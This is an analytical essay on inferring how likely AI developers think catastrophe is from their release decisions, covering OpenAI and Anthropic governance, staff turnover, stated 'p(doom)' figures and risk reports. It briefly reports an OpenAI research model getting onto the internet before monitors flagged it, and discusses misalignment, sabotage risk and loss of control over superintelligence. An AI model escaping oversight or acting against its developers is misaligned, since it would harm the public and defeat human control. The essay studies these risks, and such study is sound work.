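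Secret precautions are better evidence than public ones that a company fears a catastrophe, because they don't improve its reputation. They can still prevent an accident that would lead to a lawsuit, so the analyst has to correct for that benefit.

A restriction can also work as an advertisement, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to sell widely is telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. In the earlier example based on Claude Mythos Preview, limiting access to partners cost the company $1.5 billion. If the publicity raised the company's value by 0.3%, its owners would gain $1.5 billion, which would fully offset that loss. Outsiders could not detect an effect that small, because the company's value moves by more than 0.3% on most days.

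Anthropic's filing is some evidence against this explanation. EconoTimes reports that the company warned investors that delaying, restricting or withholding a model could harm its competitive position and customer relations. But companies have to tell investors about possible harms, and Anthropic would not mention in a section on risks that a restriction had been good publicity. Sales enquiries and internal forecasts from the weeks around the announcement would be better evidence.

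### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI and Anthropic both have structures meant to keep profit from determining their safety decisions. If these structures worked perfectly, an analyst could assume that the companies counted society's losses in full.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that its directors would consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions on safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board oversees these decisions and can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information.

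Taken literally, the duty changes B as well as L. The benefit to the world replaces the $2 billion head start, which now counts only as a means of serving the mission. A release then implies a risk of at most 0.4% if that benefit is $200 billion, or 0.04% if it is $20 billion. An analyst who knew that directors had followed their duty would still not know which figure to use.

A delay that the committee requests also implies a lower minimum probability of catastrophe than the same delay by a profit-seeking company. Suppose the committee counts the full $50 trillion loss from a catastrophe, and a three-month delay would remove all the added risk but deprive the world of $20 billion in benefits. The delay then implies a probability of at least 0.04%, a tenth of the minimum for a company that gave up $2 billion and counted only its own $500 billion loss. Kolter's two delays don't allow even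 a rough estimate, because the reasons for them are not public.

It is also unclear how much the duty affects what OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time, had any dedicated staff. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety and security decision, so the directors might treat a launch date as a commercial matter. The nonprofit also owns a stake in the company worth nearly $200 billion, so even directors who cared only about the mission might want the company to be profitable.

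The Hugging Face incident shows how little outsiders know about who makes such decisions. According to the campaign, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity on 27 June to the evaluation that later led to the attack, but advised that stopping it "was not required". It is not publicly known whether the committee heard about this. The campaign opposed the restructuring, so it may be inclined to find fault, but it credits OpenAI with keeping several commitments, including the committee's power to delay releases.

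### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic's duty is less strict. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty does not specify how much weight each interest gets. A board could say it had balanced them whether it gave harm to strangers a weight of 1%, which would put the example company's ceiling at 0.2%, or full weight, which would put it at 0.004%.

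The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the company's directors. The seven co-founders will jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither this share nor the trust's shares carry any right to profits. Ordinary investors will therefore find it very hard to remove a board that delays a profitable model.

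This arrangement protects leaders who want to count society's losses, but it does not require them to. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. He also argues that in the filing, Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That is weak evidence of its values, because a company selling shares has an obvious reason to reassure investors about its profits.

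Anthropic planned to issue the founders' share just before completing the sale of shares, so that share cannot explain the release of Claude Opus 4 or the restriction of Mythos Preview. OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general came after its release of ChatGPT agent, so it cannot explain that release either.

Neither structure justifies assuming that the company gives full weight to society's losses. An analyst should report the results at several weights, and change those weights only on evidence of how the structure affected a particular decision. Minutes showing that OpenAI's committee had stopped a profitable release against management's wishes, when no lawsuit or scandal was likely, would be good evidence. So would a record showing that Anthropic's board had quantified the harm to the public before it approved a model.

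### When incentives change the belief itself

Incentives can change what a company's leaders believe, as well as which gains and losses the company counts. Suppose a model's real added risk is 2%, but the leaders stand to make a fortune from releasing it and have come to believe the risk is 0.2%. They may have reached that belief without lying to anyone, by rerunning tests only when the results were alarming.

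The developers release the model, and the analyst correctly infers that they put the risk below 0.4%. But the real risk is 2%. Better figures for B and L would not reveal the developers' error, because the analyst is already right about what they believe.

Feynman suggested that the shuttle's managers might have exaggerated its reliability to themselves. If they did, an analyst who correctly inferred their belief from launch decisions would still have arrived at a probability of failure a thousand times lower than the engineers' estimate.

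A developer's belief is better evidence of the real risk if the developer would have believed something else had the model been dangerous. Suppose an outsider thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, then learns that its developer puts the risk below 0.4%.

- An unbiased developer would reach that conclusion about 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. The outsider's estimate should fall from 10% to about 2.4%.
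- A self-serving developer would reach it about 90% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones. The outsider's estimate should fall only to about 9%.

Bias can also lead developers to overestimate the danger. Leaders may enjoy thinking that they have built something powerful enough to be dangerous, and a company that markets itself as more careful than its competitors has a reason to find dangers.

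One check is to have people who would gain nothing from the release estimate its risk. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. If the underwriters put the risk from a model at 2% while the developer's choices implied less than 0.4%, self-serving belief would be one explanation. The developer might also know something the underwriters did not, so the underwriters would need to see the same test results.

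## Whose probability it is when the people change

A company's release decisions are made by people who discuss the danger and may disagree about it, and those people change over time. An implied probability may therefore not match anyone's actual estimate, and it can fall because different people are deciding, even if nobody has become less worried.

### Why a group may have no probability

Suppose the two developers whose choices looked identical are two directors of the example company, each with a veto over releasing a model for a $2 billion head start. One puts the added risk at 1% and the loss at $100 billion, and the other puts them at 0.1% and $1 trillion. Both estimates give an expected loss of $1 billion, which is less than the head start is worth, so both directors vote for release.

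Averaging the two directors' estimates misrepresents the company's view. The average risk is 0.55% and the average loss is $550 billion, so the expected loss is about $3 billion. On those figures the company should wait, although both directors want to release. An analyst who worked backwards from the release and the average loss would also get the wrong answer, calculating a ceiling of 2/550, or 0.36%, when the directors' average estimate is 0.55%.

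Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that no other way of averaging solves this problem in general. Their paper, *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considers rules that merge the members' probabilities, separately merge their values, and pick the option with the highest expected value. Under mild conditions, any such rule that doesn't let one member dictate will sometimes pick an option that every member thinks is worse than a particular alternative.

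For example, the analyst could use geometric means, which for two numbers means multiplying them and taking the square root. For the two directors, that gives a risk of 0.32% and a loss of $316 billion. The expected loss is then $1 billion, which is consistent with their votes. But suppose both directors value the loss at $500 billion and fear different catastrophes. One thinks release adds a 1% risk of a devastating cyberattack and a 0.01% risk of an engineered pandemic, and the other thinks the reverse. Each expects to lose about $5 billion and would wait. The geometric mean of each risk is only 0.1%, so the combined expected loss is $1 billion, which is low enough to justify release. Ordinary averages give the right answer in this case, although they gave the wrong one in the earlier example.

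Directors can decide sensibly by voting on the release itself, without agreeing on a probability of catastrophe. The company may then have no probability of its own to infer, and the analyst has to work out whose beliefs the vote reflects.

### One launch record, two beliefs

Feynman reported that shuttle managers put the chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it at 1 in 100. Both groups shared the same launch record. Suppose the break-even probability, above which a launch isn't worth the risk, was 0.1%. The managers would launch and the engineers would not. An observer would infer from the launches a believed risk of at most 0.1%, which is correct for the managers but ten times too low for the engineers. If the break-even probability was 2%, both groups would have launched, and nobody could tell from the launches that they disagreed.

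The results of the flights could not settle the disagreement quickly either. Shuttles completed 24 missions before Challenger. The chance of 24 successes in a row was about 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were. (The fleet eventually lost two vehicles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which is close to the engineers' figure.)

The night before Challenger launched, engineers at the company that built its booster rockets advised against launching in cold weather, and their managers overruled them. The presidential commission on the accident established this from people's accounts of what they had said. An analyst who knew only that the launch went ahead would not have known about the engineers' fears.

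### Who approves a release

At Anthropic, two people normally make the final decision. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July, specialists at the company draft a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether deployment or development can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually hear about the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only if marginal risk is a major part of the case for going ahead. Arguments based on marginal risk became more important when Anthropic rewrote the policy in February.

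Risk Reports come out every three to six months rather than with every release, so a single approval can cover several models. The officer also approves relevant deployment decisions, but an analyst who counted every model as a new judgment by the chief executive could easily overstate the evidence.

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or somebody he designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Before that, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The Preparedness Framework states that OpenAI's leadership can act without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms but can be reappointed. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance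 Framework refers to the same rules and also gives the board of an Irish subsidiary oversight for European purposes.

The table shows how the decision rule changes what an analyst can infer, if everyone involved accepts the example company's break-even probability of 0.4%.

| Who decides | What a release implies | What a delay implies |
|---|---|---|
| One person | That person put the added risk at 0.4% or less | That person put it at 0.4% or more |
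| Two people, who must both agree | Both put it at 0.4% or less | At least one put it at 0.4% or more |
| A majority of five | At least three put it at 0.4% or less | At least three put it at 0.4% or more |

OpenAI's rule is closest to the first row. Anthropic's is closest to the second if the chief executive and the officer can each block a release, but the policy does not specify what happens when they disagree. If a release also needed approval from Anthropic's board and trust, it would be evidence about more people, but it would limit only their estimates of marginal risk.

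A board's failure to reverse a decision is weak evidence of what its members believe, because they may never have considered the decision. An advisory group's beliefs are even harder to infer when leaders can ignore its advice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recommends that OpenAI's leaders no longer be able to override the Safety Advisory Group. A release would then also imply an upper limit on the risk the group perceived.

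OpenAI now requires safety reviews before internal use and before release, but these apparently don't change who makes the final decision. The company described the current process in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the advisory group may check the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them.

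There is less agreement about who assembles the evidence for these decisions. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team*, and said that separate research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both accounts describe responsibility divided by subject. Suppose the example company does the same, and one specialist puts the added biological risk at 0.2% while another puts the added cyber risk at 0.3%. Each figure is below the break-even probability, but together they come to 0.5%. Unless somebody adds them up, the company could release a model when its specialists' estimates imply that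 it should wait.

Some costly decisions never reach a company's leaders. 日本時事新聞 reports that when an OpenAI research model got onto the internet on 20 September, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes after that, and the company halted the job two and a half hours later. The person who halted it may not have been the one who then approved an eleven-day pause. OpenAI's systems now stop such a job automatically, which reflects the judgement of the people who wrote the rule, and they may have left the company by the time a job is stopped.

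### Selection by exit

Suppose five people at the example company vote on whether to release a model. They put the added risk at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 3%. Three of these estimates are above the break-even probability of 0.4%, so the company withholds the model. The two most worried members then resign, and the company replaces them with people who put the risk at 0.2%. Four of the five estimates are now below 0.4%, so the company releases the same model.

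Nobody changed their mind, but an analyst who treats the company as one decision-maker will first infer a probability of at least 0.4%, then one of at most 0.4%, and may conclude that new tests reassured the company. The group's average estimate did fall, from 0.96% to 0.24%, but the model is as dangerous as it was before.

The group would have released by three votes to two even if only the person at 3% had left and the replacement had put the risk at 0.2%. The replacements don't have to be unusually optimistic either. Suppose the two most worried members leave, and the company picks their successors at random from people whose views are spread like those of the original five. Each newcomer then has a 40% chance of putting the risk below the break-even probability. The group releases if at least one of them does, which has a probability of 1 − 0.6², or 64%.

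The result depends on whether the people who leave have a vote. If a chief executive who put the risk at 0.2% had decided alone, the company would have released the model both times, and its choices would not have reflected the resignations. The resignations could still affect later decisions by changing what the chief executive hears, for instance if the people who left had been running the tests that found the most problems.

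### Resignations, dismissals and arrivals

The people behind a company's early decisions may now work for a competitor. Seven people signed OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 in 2019. Three of them, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and two more, Ilya Sutskever and Miles Brundage, left OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 may therefore be better evidence about the people who now run Anthropic than about those who now run OpenAI.

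OpenAI lost many of its safety staff in 2024. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led a team working on how to control AI systems much more capable than people, resigned in May, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that safety had come second to products. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left earlier that year, told Fortune that by his own count the number of staff working on the safety of highly advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. OpenAI said that year that it was proud of its safety record.

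In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He worked on the first and largest stage of training a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that he was leaving the industry. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. Nothing suggests he had a vote on releases, so his departure probably had little direct effect on the beliefs behind Anthropic's decisions.

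His resignation was also a costly choice. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested. Suppose an employee gives up $1 million by resigning, values a catastrophe at $50 trillion, and expects the resulting publicity to remove one millionth of the risk. If reducing the risk were the only motive, the resignation would imply a risk of at least $1 million/(0.000001 × $50 trillion), or 2%. But an employee who refuses to take part in dangerous work would resign even if it removed no risk, so the calculation would not give a lower bound in that case.

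Not everyone with similar fears leaves. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon's warning but did not resign with him (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). If many worried employees stay, resignations will lower the average concern much less than in the five-person example.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October may have affected the information its leaders receive. Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued in The Atlantic that the company moved too quickly between launches to take enough care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying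 that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures". Someone can believe this without thinking that any particular release is likely to be catastrophic.

Robinson also wrote that after three and a half years he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. He must have joined in about spring 2023, around the time OpenAI launched GPT-4, so most of today's staff probably had no part in that launch. Hiring alone could explain this, since a company that grew from 500 people to 5,000 without losing anyone would be 90% newcomers. Neither Robinson's remark nor Kokotajlo's count gives a turnover rate for the people who approve releases.

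Employers also choose who leaves. Around the time Robinson resigned, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, reportedly for mishandling sensitive information. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three say they followed the company's norms at the time. They also believe the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, a chief executive could hear fewer warnings even if the remaining staff were as worried as before. This is only their side of the dispute. They also mention that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, so concern about the speed of development was not limited to the few who have left.

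On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If safety-minded staff followed this advice, the selection effect would be much stronger, because people would be leaving because of their beliefs and values. In the five-person group, all three members above 0.4% might leave. The company's implied probability could then fall while its ability to notice danger got worse. Bengio's advice might still reduce the risk if the departures slowed the companies down or persuaded governments to act.

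Worried people also join. The week Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board and its safety committee. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes him as expecting people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers build it without more robust alignment. In the example, if someone at 3% joined the five people left after the resignations, a simple majority would still vote to release, four to two. But the newcomer might persuade two of the others, and Christiano's committee can halt a release. A delay soon after he joined could therefore reflect his arrival rather than new evidence of danger.

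### Splitting the record

The simplest remedy is to divide a company's decisions into periods in which the same people made them, and to calculate a separate range for each period. The analyst has to choose which changes of people matter. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. GPT-4 and ChatGPT agent came out under the same chief executive but largely different boards. The two releases belong in the same period if Altman's judgement settled both, but not if the board had a real influence.

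Splitting the record into periods leaves little data in each. If the analyst divides forty releases with no refusals into four periods of ten, the upper limit on the rate at which the company withholds models rises from 7.2% overall to 26% in each period. Starting a new period whenever the terms of OpenAI's advisory group ended might leave only two or three decisions in some periods.

Splitting the decisions by who made them can also leave one person with only a lower bound and another with only an upper bound. The example company's decisions to buy one safeguard and decline a second imply a prior risk between 0.4% and 1%. If a new chief executive took over between the two decisions, the analyst knows only that the old one put the risk at 0.4% or more and the new one put it at 1% or less. The old chief executive's estimate could have been 10% and the new one's 0.01%.

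As a compromise, the analyst can give each period its own estimate but limit how much the estimate changes from one period to the next. For example, the analyst might assume that a change of leadership alters the company's estimate by at most a factor of three.

- A ceiling of 0.4% in one period becomes a ceiling of 1.2% in the next. If the later period's own releases imply only that the risk is below 2%, the 1.2% is an improvement.
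- A floor of 0.4% becomes a floor of about 0.13%.
- After a second change, the ceiling is 3.6% and the floor about 0.04%, so the early decisions add very little.

In the five-person group, the middle estimate fell from 0.5% to 0.2%, a factor of 2.5, so this assumption would have allowed for the change caused by the resignations. Statisticians often use a Bayesian version, which estimates how much beliefs vary between periods partly from the data. With only three or four periods, the data contain almost no information about this variation, so the result depends largely on the analyst's starting assumption about it.

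Even a perfect split cannot separate the effect of new people from the effect of new models, since a new chief executive usually decides about new products. The best evidence would be the votes of people who served both before and after the change. In the five-person example, the members at 0.1% and 0.2% vote to release both times, and the member at 0.5% votes to withhold both times. Anyone who could see those votes would know that the company had replaced some members and that the remaining members had not changed their minds.

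Companies rarely publish such votes, but they could record them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If everyone who approved a run also had to sign and date their own risk estimate, an analyst with access to the documents could track each person's estimates over time instead of guessing where to split the record.

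## Checking implied probabilities against stated ones

Signed estimates of that kind do not seem to be public yet. But leaders and researchers at several AI companies have given their own probabilities of disaster, and Anthropic grades the risks from its models in words. An analyst can compare these statements with the probabilities implied by the companies' decisions, provided both concern the same event over the same period.

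### What developers and their staff have said

AI researchers often call someone's probability of an AI catastrophe their p(doom). Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave his in response to Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low but worries about later systems that could improve themselves. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic is "not clearly on track" to solve superintelligence alignment.

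Axios and the Future of Life Institute have collected statements by other people at AI companies.

| Who and when | Event | Period | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, 2015 | "The end of the world" | None given | "Probably, most likely" |
| Elon Musk of xAI, 2024 | AI "goes bad" | None given | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
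| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Above 10% |
| Paul Christiano of OpenAI's board, 2026 | People permanently lose control of superintelligence | None given | Expects it, if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment |

Only Hubinger gave a time limit, and nobody in the table distinguished the danger posed by their own company's models from the danger posed by others'. The estimates also cover different events. *varieties of doom*, an essay on these figures, objects that the word "doom" merges different outcomes. Things could go "really, really badly" without human extinction, so Amodei's 25% does not necessarily mean that he is more worried than Hubinger. Other leaders have dismissed the danger altogether, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who called concerns about extinction "complete B.S." in 2024.

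Anthropic's official assessments use words to grade the risk that a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, contributes to a catastrophe. The first in the table below is from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Later ones include Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) and *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026).

| Date | Main models covered | Grade |
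|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use that summer | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

The document briefly gave the June grade as "low" in one part and "very low" in another, until Anthropic (2026) corrected "low" to "very low." The grades do not come with numbers, so readers could not have used one to tell which was right.

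Anthropic went further in August and set out a formula. The forum post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the company divides misalignment into kinds and, for each, multiplies the probability that it occurs, the harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. But Anthropic describes these terms in words. For severe misalignment that is widespread and undetected, the probability is "very low" and the unprevented share "somewhat low". If those words mean 0.1% and 10%, the chance of a disaster that safeguards fail to stop is 0.01%. If they mean 2% and 30%, it is 0.6%. A company with a break-even probability of 0.4% should release only in the first case.

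Anthropic said it moved from "very low" to "low" because it had become more uncertain after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Uncertainty alone can justify such a change, as Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Suppose the example company has an argument that its model carries a risk of 0.01%, but thinks the risk is 2% if the argument is wrong. If it is 99% sure of the argument, its overall probability is 0.03%. If an incident makes it only 90% sure, the probability rises to 0.21%, although the argument has not changed.

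The independent evaluator METR examined Anthropic's February claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was "very low". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim, which doesn't mean METR thought the risk was high.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five safety frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* and reported that no leading developer's framework gave any probabilities in April 2025. Anthropic's later reports are much more detailed, but still summarise each threat with a verbal grade. An analyst should check other developers' newer documents before assuming they give no numbers.

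### Putting the figures in the same units

Hubinger's 10% is for a decade, while the example company's 0.4% is for a single release. If 40 releases in that decade carry equal and independent risks, and together produce the 10%, the risk of each is

1 − (1 − 0.10)^(1/40) ≈ 0.26%.

This is below 0.4%, so somebody could hold Hubinger's view and still think each release worthwhile for the example company. (Spread over ten years instead, 10% is about 1.05% a year.)

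The result is sensitive to the number of releases. With 26 or fewer, the average risk per release would exceed 0.4%, and with 400 it would be only 0.026%. Hubinger also said "above 10%", so 0.26% is a minimum for 40 releases. If he meant 20%, the average would be 0.56%, more than the example company would accept.

The calculation assumes that all the danger comes from releases. If half the danger came from training and internal use, each release would carry only a 0.13% risk, but the company would also have to justify its internal work. The two probabilities also cover somewhat different events. The 0.4% ceiling covers every disaster that would ruin the company, and someone who gives extinction alone a 10% chance presumably gives a higher chance to all such disasters together.

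The risk is probably spread unevenly across releases. Hubinger rates current models as low-risk, so most of his 10% must come from later ones. If the first 30 of 40 releases carry a 0.01% risk each, the last ten must carry about 1% each to bring the total to 10%. By its own standards, a company that believed this could justify releasing its current models, but it should stop before the 31st release unless the gain from releasing had also grown. An observer couldn't tell from the early releases whether the company would stop.

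Early releases can also add to later danger by bringing in revenue to fund more powerful models or by making rivals hurry. If releasing a model that is harmless in itself today raised the total probability of catastrophe this decade from 10% to 10.5%, the added risk would be half a percentage point, and the example company should wait.

### Do developers believe their warnings?

After Coxon's and Hubinger's posts, many people doubted that AI researchers could really think their work might kill everyone. Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone* describes several versions of this doubt. Some people thought the posts were a publicity campaign or an attempt to raise share prices, and others thought that anyone who believed this would be bombing data centres instead of posting about it.

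Goedecke replies that many researchers see superintelligence as both a threat to humanity's long-term survival and the best hope for it. Many also think that somebody will build it even if they don't, and that the first company to succeed could stop all the others. A researcher with these beliefs has a reason to work faster. In terms of the break-even rule, they expect an enormous gain from being first and think holding back would remove little of the risk.

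Even without those beliefs, releasing a model doesn't contradict a 10% warning if each release adds 0.26% and the break-even probability is 0.4%. Amodei's 25% is harder to reconcile with releasing models, because if it referred to ruin within the same 40 releases, each would carry a risk of about 0.72%. But if he also thought a rival was 50% likely to release an equivalent model, the ceiling on the absolute risk would rise from 0.4% to 0.8%, and 0.72% would no longer exceed it.

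To show that a developer does not believe its warnings, a critic needs a stated probability for a particular model from someone who approved its release. Hubinger is not one of the two people who normally make that decision at Anthropic. The critic also needs evidence of what the company stood to gain and lose, and of how close its rivals were. If a chief executive had said that a model added a 2% risk of ruining the example company, and then released it for a head start worth $2 billion when no rival was close, either the statement or the assumed losses would have to be wrong.

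### Do the warnings prove the releases reckless?

Critics also use the warnings against the companies. Anthropic states in the prospectus for its share sale that its technology could pose a catastrophic or existential risk to humanity (The Irish Times, *Anthropic says its AI technology ‘could pose catastrophic or existential risk’*, 2026). The day before the November sale, the Center for AI Safety published a statement about the company's risk-taking. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates.

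Whether a release is reckless depends on everyone's gains and losses, not only the company's. Häggström points out that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. A 0.26% chance amounts to about 21 million deaths per release. If releasing the example model three months sooner would save 40,000 lives through faster medical research, the break-even probability of extinction is 40,000 divided by eight billion, or 0.0005%. A risk of 0.26% is about 500 times that. A developer could therefore believe its warnings and act consistently with them but still be reckless.

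But a warning about the next decade does not show that a release today adds 0.26%. Axios compares Hubinger's post to a Boeing safety chief telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The passengers would have reason to worry about Boeing's plans, but not to conclude that their own flight was dangerous. To call a particular release reckless, a critic needs an estimate of the risk that release adds, including any it adds by speeding up later models. Anthropic's "low" is too vague to provide one, because it could mean 0.0001%, which would pass the test in the example, or 0.1%, which would fail it badly.

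The critic also has to compare the release with what would happen without it. Ortutay reports that Anthropic presents even its share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. If Anthropic's withdrawal would leave the field to less careful companies, releasing could be the safer choice. Some people also expect very large benefits. Häggström explains that Scott Aaronson's 2% limit rests partly on the hope that advanced AI will save humanity from other threats.

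Häggström's own objection rests only partly on average deaths. He also objects that the people at risk have not agreed to the risk, and he thinks the companies' plans need democratic approval, though he recognises that giving everyone a personal veto would stop almost any large project. He also argues that developers should have to demonstrate beforehand that the risk is small. On that view, a company that releases a model without a convincing demonstration has acted wrongly even if the model is safe.

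### What safety frameworks leave out

Collman, Rogero and Brewer inferred developers' confidence from the early 2025 policy frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These policies usually let a company continue if its tests for foreseen dangers find nothing. That is sensible only if little danger remains from threats nobody listed, abilities the tests missed and safeguards that fail. None of the frameworks estimated this remaining risk or specified how much would be acceptable. Collman and colleagues conclude that the developers assumed without good grounds that it was small.

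Collman and colleagues' clearest example is persuasion. Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left them out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the risk well enough. The researchers reply that a company can reasonably ignore a threat if it has shown that the risk is below some figure, but not because it does not understand the threat. They want developers to publish and explain their estimates of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards, the chance that tests miss something and the risk they are willing to accept.

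Omitting a threat from a document is weaker evidence of a company's beliefs than a choice that requires it to give something up. A company might leave out a threat because it thinks the threat negligible, because it cannot write a useful rule about it, or because its lawyers advised against mentioning it. The company gives up almost nothing by leaving it out, so all three explanations are plausible. The frameworks are more useful when combined with release decisions. Suppose the example company's tests lead it to estimate a 0.1% total probability of catastrophe from the listed threats. If it then releases the model when its break-even probability is 0.4%, it acts as if everything it did not measure adds at most 0.3%. An analyst can ask whether anyone had grounds for that figure.

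Developers have a reasonable case for not publishing numbers. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that the public takes a figure from a company's safety researcher as an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Collman and colleagues accept that a number may be a guess, but want it published so that others can criticise it. They note that NASA often publishes estimates of catastrophic failure. The shuttle managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was very wrong, but Feynman could criticise it because it was a number.

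Anthropic has since answered part of the criticism. Its February report assesses the company's activities as a whole, including internal models, and considers both marginal and absolute risk. Anthropic concluded that its continued development and deployment "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to do beneficial work. Even without a number, this claim implies an upper limit on the risk. If the work were worth $200 billion to the world and a catastrophe would cost $50 trillion, Anthropic would be claiming that its activities add a risk of at most 0.4%. Nobody can do this calculation properly unless Anthropic states the benefits.

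### Combining statements with choices

People have reasons to state probabilities both lower and higher than the ones they believe. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Others suspected Hubinger of using fear as marketing shortly before Anthropic's share sale. Goedecke's best evidence against this is that people in the field have published similar warnings since at least 2008, long before they had a company like Anthropic to promote.

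Asking someone for their p(doom) can itself discourage a straight answer. *varieties of doom* describes a debating trap in which someone who gives a very low number is laughed at, while someone who says 5% has to explain why they are gambling with everybody's lives. According to Axios, 10% may be shorthand for enormous uncertainty when people inside a lab say it. A figure used that way may play no part in a release decision.

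Changes in what one person says are also hard to interpret. Altman's tone has softened since 2015. By 2025 he wrote that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". He may have found the evidence reassuring, but as head of a large company he also had more to lose by alarming people.

Economists face a similar problem when they ask people what they would do in hypothetical situations. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) uses the answers to sort people into types, without assuming that the answers are accurate. A job-seeker who reports a 90% chance of accepting every job is a different type from one who reports 90% for well-paid jobs and 10% for the rest, even if both exaggerate. The researcher then compares the actual choices of people who gave similar answers. The method works if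 whatever makes people differ in their choices also affects their answers.

A test of this on retirement used an American survey that in 2016 asked people under 65 how likely they were to be working two years later if their health was good and if it was poor. The 2018 survey recorded what had happened. People's predictions implied that poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Their actual choices implied a smaller effect, as did the estimate that combined predictions and choices.

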